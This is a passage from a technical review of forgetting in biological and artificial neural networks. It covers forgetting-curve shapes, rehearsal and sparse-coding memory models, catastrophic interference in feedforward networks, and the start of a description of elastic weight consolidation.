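A mixture of fast and slow synapses produces a power law by the same arithmetic. Only the gamma distribution gives exactly this result, but very different distributions come close. For instance, if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average approaches a curve proportional to 1/t. The rates must vary widely, because averaging people with nearly equal rates gives a nearly exponential curve.

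Some real data show the effect. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* (2015) measured a simple perceptual memory related to the sense of balance. For individual participants, a power function's typical error was on average 31% larger than an exponential's. When a single curve of each type was fitted to all 921 measurements, the difference was negligible.

Averaging doesn't always mislead, however. In simulated experiments with 20 people who forgot exponentially at randomly varying rates, the power function fitted the average better only 5% of the time. Large systematic differences are more likely to mislead, and so is measurement noise near zero. Recall can't be negative, so random errors in very low scores tend to push the average up and give the curve a false tail. With strong noise, the power function fitted better in 97% of the simulations, although every simulated person forgot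 exponentially.

Wixted and Ebbesen replied in 1997 that their conclusion did not depend on the method of averaging. They also fitted each participant separately, and a power function still fit much better than an exponential. This answers the objection about averaging over people, but not the one about averaging over items. Murre and Chessa point out that one person's curve is itself an average over items that may fade at different rates. Ebbinghaus's curve, for example, combines easily learned syllables at the ends of each row with harder ones in the middle.

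Other studies of individuals also disagree about which function fits best. One experiment tested the same participants from one minute to 28 days after learning. An exponential fitted the individual data best, but a statistical comparison that allowed for the functions' ability to imitate each other favoured a power law. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* estimated memory strength from response times instead of counting correct answers. The estimated strength closely followed a power function of the number of items seen since. This is some evidence that the memory trace itself decays as a power law, though it depends on the model of recognition used to make the estimates.

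A power law is usually not the best fit to published group data, although it should be if averaging alone produced it. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, fitted five functions to 916 data sets from 256 papers and found that the power function was the best fit least often. A logarithmic function was the best fit most often, closely followed by a straight line and an exponential in the square root of time. They did not include a plain exponential. However, in *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* (2024), the power law was the best fit of four functions, with the logarithm close behind.

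These rankings are weak evidence for any particular formula. Half of the data sets in the survey had no more than four retention intervals, which makes it hard to distinguish one two-parameter curve from another. The quality of the logarithmic and power fits also had a correlation of 0.98 across data sets. The evidence that human forgetting is gradual is much stronger, so a network model should first reproduce a gradual decline with a long tail.

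### Why equal memories fail together

Without rehearsal, all of a network's memories start equally strong and decay at the same rate, so they all cross the recall threshold at the same age. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people, treating an item as recallable when its strength is above a threshold. The forgetting curve is a step if all items are equally strong, whatever formula describes their decay, but becomes smooth if their strengths vary, because some items cross the threshold earlier than others. The model predicts that when people have learned a set of items well and about equally, recall should decline in a nearly straight line, or slowly at first and then faster. An experiment with 99 participants supported this prediction.

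Varying the starting strengths of memories would also smooth a network's forgetting curve, but would not give it a long tail. With exponential decay, a memory that starts at strength A₀ reaches the threshold A_c after a time τ ln(A₀/A_c), where τ is the decay time of the synapses, counted in new memories. Doubling the starting strength makes the memory last only 0.69τ longer. To last 10τ, it would have to start at about 22,000 times the threshold. Shaham and colleagues point out that such memories would be extremely rare under any distribution of starting strengths, because strong memories add interference, which raises the threshold.

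### Rehearsal at random times

Shaham and colleagues made their network's memories last longer by having it rehearse them. During rehearsal, the network returns to a stored pattern without an outside cue, and Hebbian learning strengthens that pattern again. Animal experiments support this idea. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* (Fiebig and Lansner, 2014) describes recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories of facts and events. In sleeping rats, cells there become active in the same order as during earlier waking experience. Interrupting this replay with electrical stimulation impairs memory, which suggests that replay helps preserve it.

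In the model, a new memory starts with a trace of 1, which decays with the time constant τ. Each rehearsal adds a fixed amount b. Rehearsals occur at random, at an average rate of

λ · F(A/A_c),

where A is the memory's present trace, λ is the maximum rate and F is the size of its basin of attraction. The reasoning is that a network wandering among its states is more likely to fall into a large basin than a small one. A strong memory therefore gets more rehearsals, which keep it strong. Below the threshold A_c, the basin vanishes, rehearsal stops and the trace decays for good.

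The main simulation had N = 8,000 neurons, with 1% active in each memory, and τ = 160. The maximum rate was five rehearsals per decay time (λτ = 5), each adding b = 0.3. Rehearsal can therefore add about 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to a trace in one decay time. Decay removes an amount proportional to the trace, so rehearsal and decay balance when the trace is near 1.5. Most memories rise from 1 to about this level and then fluctuate around it. As the number of memories grows, the interference and the threshold rise until the network loses old memories as fast as it gains new ones. The threshold then stays at about 0.4.

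A memory disappears when chance leaves it without enough rehearsals. A trace at 1.5 takes about 1.3τ, or a little over 200 new memories, to decay to the threshold. At the maximum rate, six or seven rehearsals would normally occur in that time, and the chance of none is below 1%. A trace can also decay over several shorter gaps between rehearsals, and its rehearsals become rarer as it weakens. Some memories are lost in less than one decay time, while others last for hundreds.

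Once a memory has reached the stable level, its strength and its risk of failing soon barely depend on its age. They are about the same for a memory that is 2,000 patterns old as for one that is 1,000 patterns old. This constant risk makes the forgetting curve exponential. In the main simulation, its time constant was about 18τ, or 2,900 new memories. By the formula for pure decay, the same network without rehearsal would lose every memory more than about 490 patterns old.

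More rehearsal makes some memories last longer but causes others to be lost early. With ten rehearsals per decay time, each adding 0.25, Shaham and colleagues needed two exponentials to fit the curve, with time constants of about τ and about 38τ (6,100 new memories). Here the strong old memories cause so much interference that the threshold comes close to the starting strength of new ones. Many new memories fail before their first few rehearsals, which causes the initial drop. Those that survive last about twice as long as in the main simulation. The network can recall the most memories when bλτ is close to 1, the largest value at which nearly all new memories become established.

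Each memory in these simulations becomes unrecallable at a definite moment, when its trace crosses the threshold. The curve is gradual only as an average over many memories, a point the averaging debate also raised about people. Because memories are lost at separate moments, an old one can outlast a newer one.

### When the curve becomes a power law

In these simulations, all synapses decay at the same rate and the forgetting curve has an exponential tail. To get a power law, Shaham and colleagues gave each synapse its own decay time. They drew these times from a distribution in which the probability of a time τ is proportional to τ^(−(α+1)), above some minimum. The result depends on α:

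- When α is between about 1 and 1.8, synapses with many different decay times contribute to recall, and the curve is close to a power law. At α = 1.5, the exponent was about 1.
- When α is large, most synapses have decay times near the minimum, and the curve is roughly exponential again.

In this model, recall follows a power law only if the network has both random rehearsal and a spread of decay times. With a spread of decay times but no rehearsal, the network still has a sharp horizon when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, very slow synapses accumulate so much interference that the network loses all its memories.

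This result meets Gros's strict definition of fading memory more fully than a multi-state synapse does, because both recall and the trace follow an approximate power law. But the network's coding is sparse, not distributed in Gros's sense. The level of activity enters the equations mainly through the interference and the threshold, so the same mechanism might work with patterns in which half the neurons are active, but Shaham and colleagues did not simulate that case.

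### Capacity in larger networks

Rehearsal matters most when synapses are short-lived. A network without rehearsal can hold thousands of memories if its decay time τ grows in proportion to its number of neurons N, but Shaham and colleagues consider this biologically implausible in large networks. If τ stays fixed, the number of recallable memories grows only with the logarithm of N. At τ = 160, doubling N adds about 55 memories.

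With rehearsal, the number grows as a power of N. When nearly all memories become established, the exponent is approximately

λτ / (2 + λτ).

Capacity grows as the number of neurons raised to the power of about 0.71 for five rehearsals per decay time and 0.83 for ten. This exponent approaches 1 as rehearsals become more frequent. At five rehearsals, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the capacity by about 1.6. The approximation agrees reasonably well with the simulations. The number of established memories falls when rehearsal is too strong, so each strengthening step must be smaller when the rehearsal rate is higher.

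### Simulated brain damage

The model also reproduces a pattern that doctors see after some brain injuries. Patients may lose memories from shortly before the injury while keeping older ones (Ribot's law), and they may have trouble forming new memories.

Shaham and colleagues simulated damage by adding continual random noise to the synapses. The neurons had a fixed firing threshold, so extra interference could make the whole network overactive. The noise briefly prevented the network from recalling any memory and stopped all rehearsal. Traces then decayed, interference fell, and rehearsal resumed after roughly one decay time. Established memories were strong enough to survive the interruption, but many memories stored around the time of the damage were not. Memories stored later did nearly as well as in an undamaged network.

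Deleting 10% of the synapses, by contrast, weakened memories of all ages, and the losses developed slowly. Lowering the neurons' firing threshold reversed part of the loss but did not help against noise. In a network without rehearsal, either kind of damage only shortens the memory horizon, so recent memories never become more vulnerable than older ones.

### What the model leaves out

The model's main gap is that the network doesn't generate its own rehearsals. Shaham and colleagues calculated the memory strengths separately, using the assumed link between basin size and rehearsal rate. They then built the weights from those strengths and checked which patterns the network could hold when started from a perfect copy of each. These tests confirm that a network with such weights has a smooth forgetting curve, but not that a network left to itself would rehearse its memories at the right rates.

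The model also simplifies the biology. Each synapse can be either positive or negative, whereas a real neuron usually either excites or inhibits all its targets. The stored patterns are random and unrelated. The time scale is uncertain because nobody knows how often the brain stores a lasting new memory. With a rough guess of tens of months for the synaptic decay time, the model gives average memory lifetimes of several years. Shaham and colleagues call this estimate speculative.

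The earlier model by Fiebig and Lansner does generate its own replay. Its three connected networks represent the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex. They have 50, 250 and 500 units, with learning time constants corresponding to three minutes, three hours and six days. Active units gradually become less responsive, which moves a network from one stored pattern to another. Each network's replay trains the next, slower one. The system can keep learning and forgetting without a total collapse, and simulated damage to its hippocampus causes both kinds of amnesia.

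Fiebig and Lansner show how replay can arise and move a memory from a fast network to a slow one, but they simulated one small system and did not work out how its capacity would grow with size. Shaham and colleagues calculate that growth for a single network but assume that replay occurs. Both models use sparse activity, with between 1% and 10% of units active.

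## Does sparse coding prevent the collapse?

Sparse coding lets a network store many more patterns before it collapses, but doesn't prevent the collapse. Gros's claim covers only networks with distributed coding, but sparse networks can also be overloaded. If a sparse network keeps adding patterns and has no way to remove old ones, it eventually loses them all.

### Why sparse patterns interfere less

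Two random patterns with few active neurons rarely share many of them. In a network of 10,000 neurons, two patterns with half the neurons active share about 2,500 of their 5,000 active neurons. If only 1% of the neurons are active, the two patterns share about one of their 100.

Misha Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman calculated in 1988 how much sparse coding helps. In their version of the Hebbian rule, active neurons have the value 1 and inactive ones 0, and the rule subtracts the average activity f from each value before multiplying. The weight between two neurons that are active independently of each other is then near zero. If we scale the weights so that a stored pattern's active neurons receive an input 1 higher than its inactive ones, the interference from the other patterns has a variance of about αf. Sparser patterns therefore allow a higher load α.

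The limit depends mainly on the inactive neurons, because there are so many of them. If 1% of the inactive neurons switched on by mistake in a network with 1% activity, about half of the active neurons would be wrong. The chance of such a mistake must therefore stay below about f. With a firing threshold close to 1, this chance is roughly e^(−1/(2αf)). Setting it equal to f gives the capacity per neuron:

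α = 1 / (2f |ln f|).

This is Tsodyks and Feigelman's result, and it holds for a very large network as f approaches zero. Feng and Brunel (2021) found in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* that real networks approach it extremely slowly. At f = 0.01, the formula gives 10.9 patterns per neuron. The best threshold at that activity level is about 0.61, and Feng and Brunel's correction multiplies the capacity by the square of the threshold, which reduces it to about 4 patterns per neuron.

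Four patterns per neuron is still 29 times the limit for half-active patterns, but each pattern contains much less information. A pattern with 1% activity carries only 0.08 bits per neuron, compared with one bit for a half-active pattern, so the total information in the network rises by a factor of about 2.4.

Above its capacity, the sparse network has no recall states left. Feng and Brunel's equations agreed well with simulations of 4,000 neurons with 2% activity. As with half-active patterns, all the traces are equally strong, so in a large network all the patterns fail together.

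The size of the gain depends on the learning rule. Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, tested seven rules in networks of N units with √N of them active. The capacities of all seven fitted the form C/(f |ln f|), but C was well below the theoretical 1/2, at 0.043 for the simplest Hebbian rule, 0.086 for Tsodyks and Feigelman's and 0.148 for the best, which derives its weights from probability theory. These values are low partly because the network had to recall 90% of the patterns without error, from cues with a tenth of their active units redrawn at random.

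Lansner and colleagues describe the breakdown under overload as gradual. In a network of 400 units, the share of patterns recalled without error declined over a range of loads. But chance differences between patterns would make even a sudden collapse look gradual in a network this small.

### Synapses that only switch on

The Willshaw network, which David Willshaw and colleagues described in 1969, is the simplest sparse memory. Each synapse is either off or on. It switches on the first time a pattern activates both of its neurons, and then stays on.

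A random pattern activates both neurons of a given pair with probability f². After P patterns, the fraction of synapses that are on is therefore

1 − (1 − f²)^P.

With f = 0.01, half of the synapses are on after about 6,900 patterns, and about 97% after five times as many.

To recall a pattern, the network activates every neuron that has an "on" synapse from each active neuron in the cue. If the cue contains no wrong neurons, this always includes the neurons that belong to the pattern. A neuron outside the pattern is activated only if other patterns have switched on all the synapses it needs. With 100 active neurons in the cue and a fraction p of synapses on, the chance of this is about p^100. The table applies this formula to a network of 10,000 neurons with 100 active in each pattern. The formula treats synapses as independent, which somewhat understates the errors.

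| Patterns stored | Synapses on | Wrong neurons, complete cue | Wrong neurons, half of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,900 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 13,900 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 20,800 | 87.5% | 0 | 13 |
| 27,700 | 94% | 16 | 390 |
| 34,700 | 97% | 410 | 2,000 |

When 97% of the synapses are on, even a perfect cue activates four times as many wrong neurons as right ones. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the wrong neurons receive exactly as much input as the right ones. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues note in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) that this kind of network forgets catastrophically even before all its synapses are on. In the example, recall from half a cue starts to fail when about 83% are on.

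This loss fits Gros's description of erasure better than the collapse of a Hopfield network does, because subtracting some of the patterns can reverse a Hopfield network's collapse. A Willshaw synapse's weight does not show how many patterns used it, so patterns cannot be subtracted from the weights. Once every synapse is on, the weights contain no information about any pattern.

### Protecting old memories by running out of synapses

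Knoblauch and colleagues propose that the brain avoids this collapse through structural plasticity, the growth and removal of synapses. In their model, a synapse can grow only where the branches of two neurons come close enough. A new synapse is silent at first. If a memory needs a connection there, the synapse becomes strong and stable. Otherwise it eventually disappears, and another grows at a random place. The total number of synapses stays constant.

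As the network learns, more of its synapses become stable and fewer remain free to change. If the total number of synapses is smaller than the number that can be on at the capacity limit, the network can never reach that limit. It gradually loses the ability to learn but keeps its old memories, unlike a palimpsest network, which keeps learning by overwriting old memories.

The evidence comes from simulations of two groups of 1,000 neurons, in which patterns in the first group had to trigger associated patterns in the second. Each pattern had 50 active neurons, and each cue contained 45 of these plus 5 wrong ones. The network stored 25 blocks of memories one after another. Without structural plasticity, recall of all the blocks failed near the capacity limit, whereas with it the early blocks stayed intact and the network stored later ones less and less well.

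The first simulation had 12 memories per block and the second had only 4, so they don't show how the networks compare at equal load. Structural plasticity acted only on the connections between the two groups, while the recurrent connections within each group had fixed wiring. Storing 100 patterns of this kind switches on only about 22% of such recurrent synapses. The simulation therefore didn't test whether structural plasticity can protect a recurrent network that is close to its limit.

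The model offers another explanation for why brain damage can spare old memories. Older memories have more of the synapses they need, because they were stored when more synapses were free. Knoblauch and colleagues switched off half the neurons in one group, which impaired recent memories most. Shaham and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from repeated rehearsal.

### The limit, and what happens beyond it

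Sparse coding determines the capacity limit, but what happens beyond that limit depends on how the network handles old weights. The table shows both effects for 10,000 neurons. The figures for decaying weights assume the best decay rate, and the figure for sparse patterns comes from Shaham and colleagues' formula.

| Active neurons per pattern | Old weights kept in full | Old weights decay |
|---|---|---|
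| 50% | loses everything above about 1,400 patterns | keeps about the latest 500 |
| 1% | loses everything above about 40,000 patterns | keeps about the latest 17,000 |

Sparse patterns also last longer in synapses with limited strength, because each new pattern changes fewer synapses. A Willshaw network can keep half its synapses on by switching off a random one for every one that a new pattern switches on. Right after this network stores a pattern, all the synapses between the pattern's active neurons are on. As it stores more patterns, the share of those synapses that are on gradually falls back to half.

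With 1% activity, each new pattern switches on only one in 10,000 of the synapses that are off. The fraction of a memory's synapses that are still on therefore takes about 3,500 patterns to lose half its excess over one half, compared with fewer than two patterns at 50% activity. In the sparse network of 10,000 neurons, each neuron in a memory still has "on" synapses from about 75 of the memory's 100 neurons after 3,500 patterns. A neuron outside the memory has them from about 50, give or take five or six, so a suitable threshold can still separate most of the memory's neurons from most of the others.

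Patterns can't become ever sparser, however. With only a few active neurons, the difference between 75% and 50% would be lost in random variation.

### Memories as fully connected groups

Gros's own memory networks, described in *Neural networks with transient state dynamics* (2007), use sparse coding. Each memory is a clique, a group of neurons that all excite one another. Neurons without an excitatory connection inhibit each other, so an active clique silences the rest of the network.

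Even a small network can contain many cliques. If each pair of N neurons has an excitatory connection with probability p, the expected number of cliques with Z neurons is

(number of ways to choose Z neurons from N) × p^(Z(Z−1)/2) × (1 − p^Z)^(N−Z).

The second factor is the chance that every pair in the group is connected. The third is the chance that no outside neuron connects to the whole group, since a group with such a neuron would be part of a larger clique. With 100 neurons and p = 0.2, the formula gives about 830 cliques, most of them with three or four neurons. A network of the same size could recall only about 14 patterns if half the neurons were active in each.

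But these 830 cliques arise from random wiring, and a useful memory must store the patterns it receives. Storing chosen patterns can create false cliques. For example, storing the pairs AB, BC and CA also connects the whole group ABC. Gros and Kaczor (2009), in *Semantic learning in autonomously active recurrent neural networks*, count a group as a memory only if it is not part of a larger one, so the false memory ABC replaces all three real ones. If connections only accumulate, the network eventually becomes one clique of all its neurons.

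In *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity*, Gripon and Berrou (2011) reduced the number of false cliques by dividing the neurons into clusters and letting each memory use exactly one neuron per cluster. With 100 neurons in each cluster, the fraction of connections present grows at the same rate as in the Willshaw example. Once nearly all connections are present, the network can no longer retrieve what it learned.

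Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* that, with a strict enough threshold, every pattern stored in such a network remains stable, however many it has learned. But they prove that a sufficiently overloaded network also accepts almost any random pattern as one it has stored. In a network with eight clusters of 100 neurons, a random pattern passes as a memory if all 28 connections between its neurons exist. After the network has learned about 35,000 patterns, roughly 40% of random patterns would pass.

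Cliques can share neurons, so related memories can share features. But connections that are only on or off are poor at finding what related examples have in common. Lansner and colleagues trained networks only on distorted copies of patterns, then tested whether the networks could recover the originals. The Willshaw rule failed entirely, because a single accidental coincidence switches a synapse on permanently. Rules with graded weights succeeded, often after about five copies of each pattern, because accidental features mostly average out.

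### Spreading memories over separate locations

Sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988, works more like computer memory. It has a very large number of storage locations, each with a fixed address. Each address and each memory is a list of numbers, typically 10,000 long. A cue activates the small fraction of locations whose addresses resemble it. The system stores a memory by adding it to the contents of every active location, and recalls one by combining the contents of the active locations.

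Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, argues that such a memory degrades gracefully as it fills up because the addresses never change. Fixed addresses keep dissimilar memories mostly apart, and the accuracy of a single reading should fall gradually, like that of a single update of a Hopfield network. But fixed addresses don't remove old memories, so if the system only adds to its locations, interference grows and memories of every age become harder to read.

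Kanerva relies largely on the memory's size to prevent the collapse. The human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, has about 50 billion granule cells, which correspond to storage locations in this theory. Kanerva estimates that they could store one memory every minute for 100 years. That is about 53 million memories, with roughly 950 cells for each, so the memory would not fill up within a person's lifetime.

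The system generalises between cues that look similar because they activate many of the same locations. Cues that look different activate almost entirely different locations, even if they mean the same thing, so learning one has little effect on the system's response to the other.

Giving each memory its own neuron or slot removes the interference altogether. Gros notes that capacity then falls back to being proportional to the size of the network, since N neurons can hold only N memories. When all the slots are full, the system must either refuse new memories or overwrite old ones, and overwriting a slot destroys only the memory in it. (Some language models use sparse memory slots in a less extreme way.)

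Knoblauch and colleagues object that the brain would need some mechanism to assign a free neuron to each new memory, and that most of the adult brain shows little sign of growing new neurons. Storing each memory in its own slot also doesn't, by itself, combine related memories. A system that stores 20 distorted copies of a pattern in 20 slots can find the copy closest to a cue, but it needs another step to work out the original pattern.

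### Connections among larger groups

Dense associative memories are Hopfield networks, like those Clark studied, in which groups of n neurons interact instead of pairs. Löwe and Vermet (2026) combined this idea with sparse coding in *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities*. When half of the N neurons are active in each pattern, capacity grows as N^(n−1). They proved that when only about log N neurons are active in each pattern, a network can store a number of patterns proportional to (N/log N)^n. For 10,000 neurons, going from pairs to groups of three multiplies (N/log N)^n by about 1,100 and the number of possible weights by about 3,300.

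Sparse coding only postpones the collapse for any fixed group size. In one of Löwe and Vermet's models, a weight switches on when all n neurons in its group are active in the same pattern, and it never switches off. With 1% activity, half of the weights are on after about 693,000 patterns with groups of three, compared with 6,900 with groups of two. A long enough stream of patterns still switches on every weight. Clark found that the versions in which half the neurons are active also collapse abruptly.

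Löwe and Vermet's theorems show that any given stored pattern is very likely to survive one update at the stated loads. They don't guarantee that all patterns are stable at once or that the network can repair a damaged cue, and they don't describe what happens beyond the limit.

In some dense associative memories, capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network may never reach its limit in practice. But the number of possible interactions also becomes enormous, so computer programs usually keep a list of the stored patterns and compare the network's state with each one. The list grows with every new pattern. When it runs out of space, the program must either reject new patterns or delete old ones, just like a system with one slot per memory.

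## Why do networks forget when trained on one task after another?

Networks forget an old task while learning a new one because the two tasks share weights. Each change that corrects an error on the new task also alters the network's answers on the old one. This happens even in feedforward networks, which have no loops. It can also happen in a single unit with two weights, even when some setting of those weights would satisfy both tasks.

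### Two examples and two weights

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that such a unit has to learn two examples:

- For the input (1, 0), the output should be 1.
- For the input (0.5, 0.866), the output should be −1.

Both inputs have length 1. Their overlap, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, is 0.5. To learn an example, the unit calculates its error (the target minus its output) and adds the error times the input to its weights. Because both inputs have length 1, one step removes the whole error on that example.

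The unit's weights start at zero and become (1, 0) after it learns the first example. These weights give 0.5 for the second input, so the error is −1.5. The unit adds −1.5 × (0.5, 0.866), and its weights become (0.25, −1.299). Its output for the second example is now correct, but its output for the first has fallen from 1 to 0.25. The change of −0.75 is the error on the new example multiplied by the overlap. With no overlap, the first output would have stayed at 1.

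Learning more slowly makes no difference to how much the network forgets. Every step on the second example moves the weights along the same line, so the effects on the first example add up, and many small steps end at the same place as one large one.

Yet the weights (1, −1.732) satisfy both examples, and the unit converges to them if training alternates between the two. After it relearns the first example and then the second, its output for the first is 0.81. The next two rounds bring it to 0.95 and 0.99. Each round reduces the error to a quarter of its previous value.

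The unit also retains some of what it learned from the first example when training doesn't alternate between the two. If it had learned only the second example, its output for the first input would be −0.5, which is further from the target than the 0.25 it gives after learning the first example and then the second.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen found the same problem in a network that learned sums. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (those between input and output) and 24 output units. It learned by backpropagation, which works backward from the output error to find how each weight should change. It first learned to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that its accuracy at adding 1 fell from 100% to 57% after one training pass through the sums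 that add 2, and to 30% after two passes.

Each digit in these sums activated three neighbouring input units, and consecutive digits shared two of them. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 therefore shared six of their seven active units, although the answers differ.

McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to simulate a 1959 experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cues with new words. After learning the second list, people still recalled more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

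Ratcliff (1990), *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognise items studied one after another. The networks learned to reproduce each item at their output, so a close copy suggested that the item was familiar. Ratcliff found that the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning could also make them worse at telling studied items from new ones, because a network that becomes good at copying will copy unfamiliar items well too.

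### How much the network still knows

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment with 16 sums in each set. The average number of ones the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then tested whether the network had really lost the ones. After 40 passes through the twos, it got 12.5% of the ones right. Three passes of retraining raised this to 86%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

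This recovery makes the old sums seem better preserved than they were. The retraining included new sums with 3, and over the first five passes the network did about as well on these threes as on the ones. Much of what it had kept may therefore have been general, such as how the digits are coded. Over 25 passes, however, the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, which is better evidence that traces of the old sums survived. In a control network that learned both sets from the start, the two were equally easy.

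Overlapping the lessons prevented most of the loss, even though the network did not see every problem throughout its training. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schoolchildren keep practising old sums while they learn new ones. They trained a network in five overlapping stages that gradually brought in the twos, threes, fours and fives and phased out the ones. The network still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had last seen them, during which it had practised other sums 2,730 times.

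Training on old and new tasks together requires access to old examples. Van de Ven and colleagues note that companies often retrain a network from scratch on all their data, despite the cost, because even continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. If the network is always told which task it faces, it can avoid all forgetting by using a separate set of weights for each task, but then what it learns on one task can't help with another.

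### Overlapping hidden representations

In a network with hidden units, forgetting depends on how much two items overlap in the hidden layer. Two inputs that look different can activate the same hidden units, and the outputs for both then depend on the same weights. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that this overlap directly causes catastrophic forgetting. French measured it by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

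In a network with linear output units, backpropagation changes each output weight in proportion to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it. Learning a new item therefore barely changes the weights from hidden units that are inactive for that item, so the network should still give the same answer to old items that rely on those units.

French reduced the overlap with a method called activation sharpening. At each training step, it moved the most active hidden units a fifth of the way toward full activity and reduced the activity of all the others by a fifth. It then adjusted the incoming weights to make this pattern more likely next time. The network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. It learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. French then counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the first eleven.

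| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| none | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

The networks that relearned faster generally had less overlap between their hidden patterns. These are averages over twenty runs, and French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the longer relearning times may be underestimates. Relearning time also measures only how quickly old associations come back, and even when they came back faster, the network usually did very badly on them when first tested again.

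Less overlap also makes it harder for a network to generalise, meaning to apply what it has learned about one item to similar ones. French expected sharpening to weaken generalisation but had not yet measured by how much. Sharpening is a form of sparse coding, which also reduces interference in recurrent memories by reducing overlap.

Hidden patterns can stay distributed without overlapping much. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a method that used a second network to learn a prototype for each desired output. The method then made each of the main network's hidden patterns more like its prototype and less like the previous item's pattern. This significantly reduced forgetting. Another method first trained the network on many items of the same kind, so later items mostly fitted the regularities it had already learned and required smaller corrections.

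### Similar tasks and larger networks

Two tasks may interfere most when they are moderately similar. Suppose that a single rule determines the targets for both inputs of the linear unit, and let c be their overlap. The more similar the inputs are, the more each correction spills over, but the smaller the correction needs to be, because what the unit learned from the first input already gives nearly the right answer for the second. Averaged over possible rules, the squared damage to the first answer is proportional to

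c²(1 − c²).

This is zero for unrelated inputs (c = 0) and for identical ones (c = 1), and highest at c = 0.71. When the targets conflict, as in the first example, forgetting increases with similarity. If the targets are 1 and −1, the first output falls by c(1 + c), which is 0.75 at an overlap of 0.5 and 1.71 at an overlap of 0.9.

Larger neural networks still forgot earlier tasks when trained on new ones. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers on three pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels in a different order for each. Another pair used reviews of two kinds of product, and the third paired reviews with digits. In all three cases, training with dropout, which randomly switches off units,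 gave the best results on the old task, the new task and combinations of the two.

Dropout may reduce forgetting partly because it works well with larger networks, which have capacity to spare after the first task. But for the reviews and digits, the best networks trained with dropout were usually smaller than those trained without it, and they still forgot less. Goodfellow and colleagues had no explanation for this.

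More hidden units don't necessarily reduce overlap. If a hidden layer's incoming weights are random, adding units brings the overlap between two inputs' hidden patterns closer to a fixed value, which is usually not zero. Hetherington and Seidenberg got similar results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units.

Jacopo Graldi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that making a network wider helps only if it makes the hidden units change less during training. That depends on how the weights and learning rates are scaled as the network grows. They found that large changes in the hidden units are useful only when the tasks are very similar, and that as tasks become less similar, the network can shift from forgetting little to forgetting a lot.

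### Does repeated training slow forgetting?

Training a network on a task for longer before switching to the next doesn't protect it from forgetting. French observed that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times. The linear unit is an extreme case, since further training doesn't change its weights once its error is zero.

Practice spread over time does help. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image-recognition network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. They added one question at a time and trained on the new and old questions together until the network was at least 95% accurate on each. In each round, half of the training examples were for the newest question, and the rest were split equally among the old ones.

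To measure forgetting, Davidson and Mozer copied the network at the start of each round and trained the copy only on the new question. The more rounds of training an old question had received, the more slowly the copy forgot it. The network also needed less and less retraining to bring an old question back to 95% accuracy. But learning the second question severely disrupted the first. Experiments with only two tasks may therefore overstate how much a network forgets after it has learned several related ones.

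Davidson and Mozer then compared two formulas for the forgetting curve. They converted accuracy into a memory strength m, which is 0 when the network guesses and 1 when it is always right. After t batches of training on the new question, the two formulas give

m = a·e^(−bt) (exponential),

m = a(1 + ct)^(−b) (power law).

They fitted each formula to the first half of each curve and used it to predict the second half. There were 45 curves, one for each combination of an old question and a later round, with data from 67 repetitions of the experiment.

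| | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, first half (fitted) | 0.0045 | 0.0198 |
| Mean squared error, second half (predicted) | 0.0232 | 0.0192 |

Neither formula was clearly better. The power law fitted the first half much better, but it has an extra parameter, which makes a close fit easier. The exponential predicted the second half slightly better, and was better for only 24 of the 45 curves. Davidson and Mozer used the exponential to compare rates of forgetting. The network forgot gradually, and more slowly with practice, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was fading memory in Gros's strict sense.

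### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent forgetting without old examples by making the weights that matter for old tasks harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. After each task, the method records every weight's value wᵢ* and estimates its importance Fᵢ, which measures how strongly the network's answers on that task depend on it. While learning the next task, the network minimises

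error on the new task + (λ/2) · [F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …].

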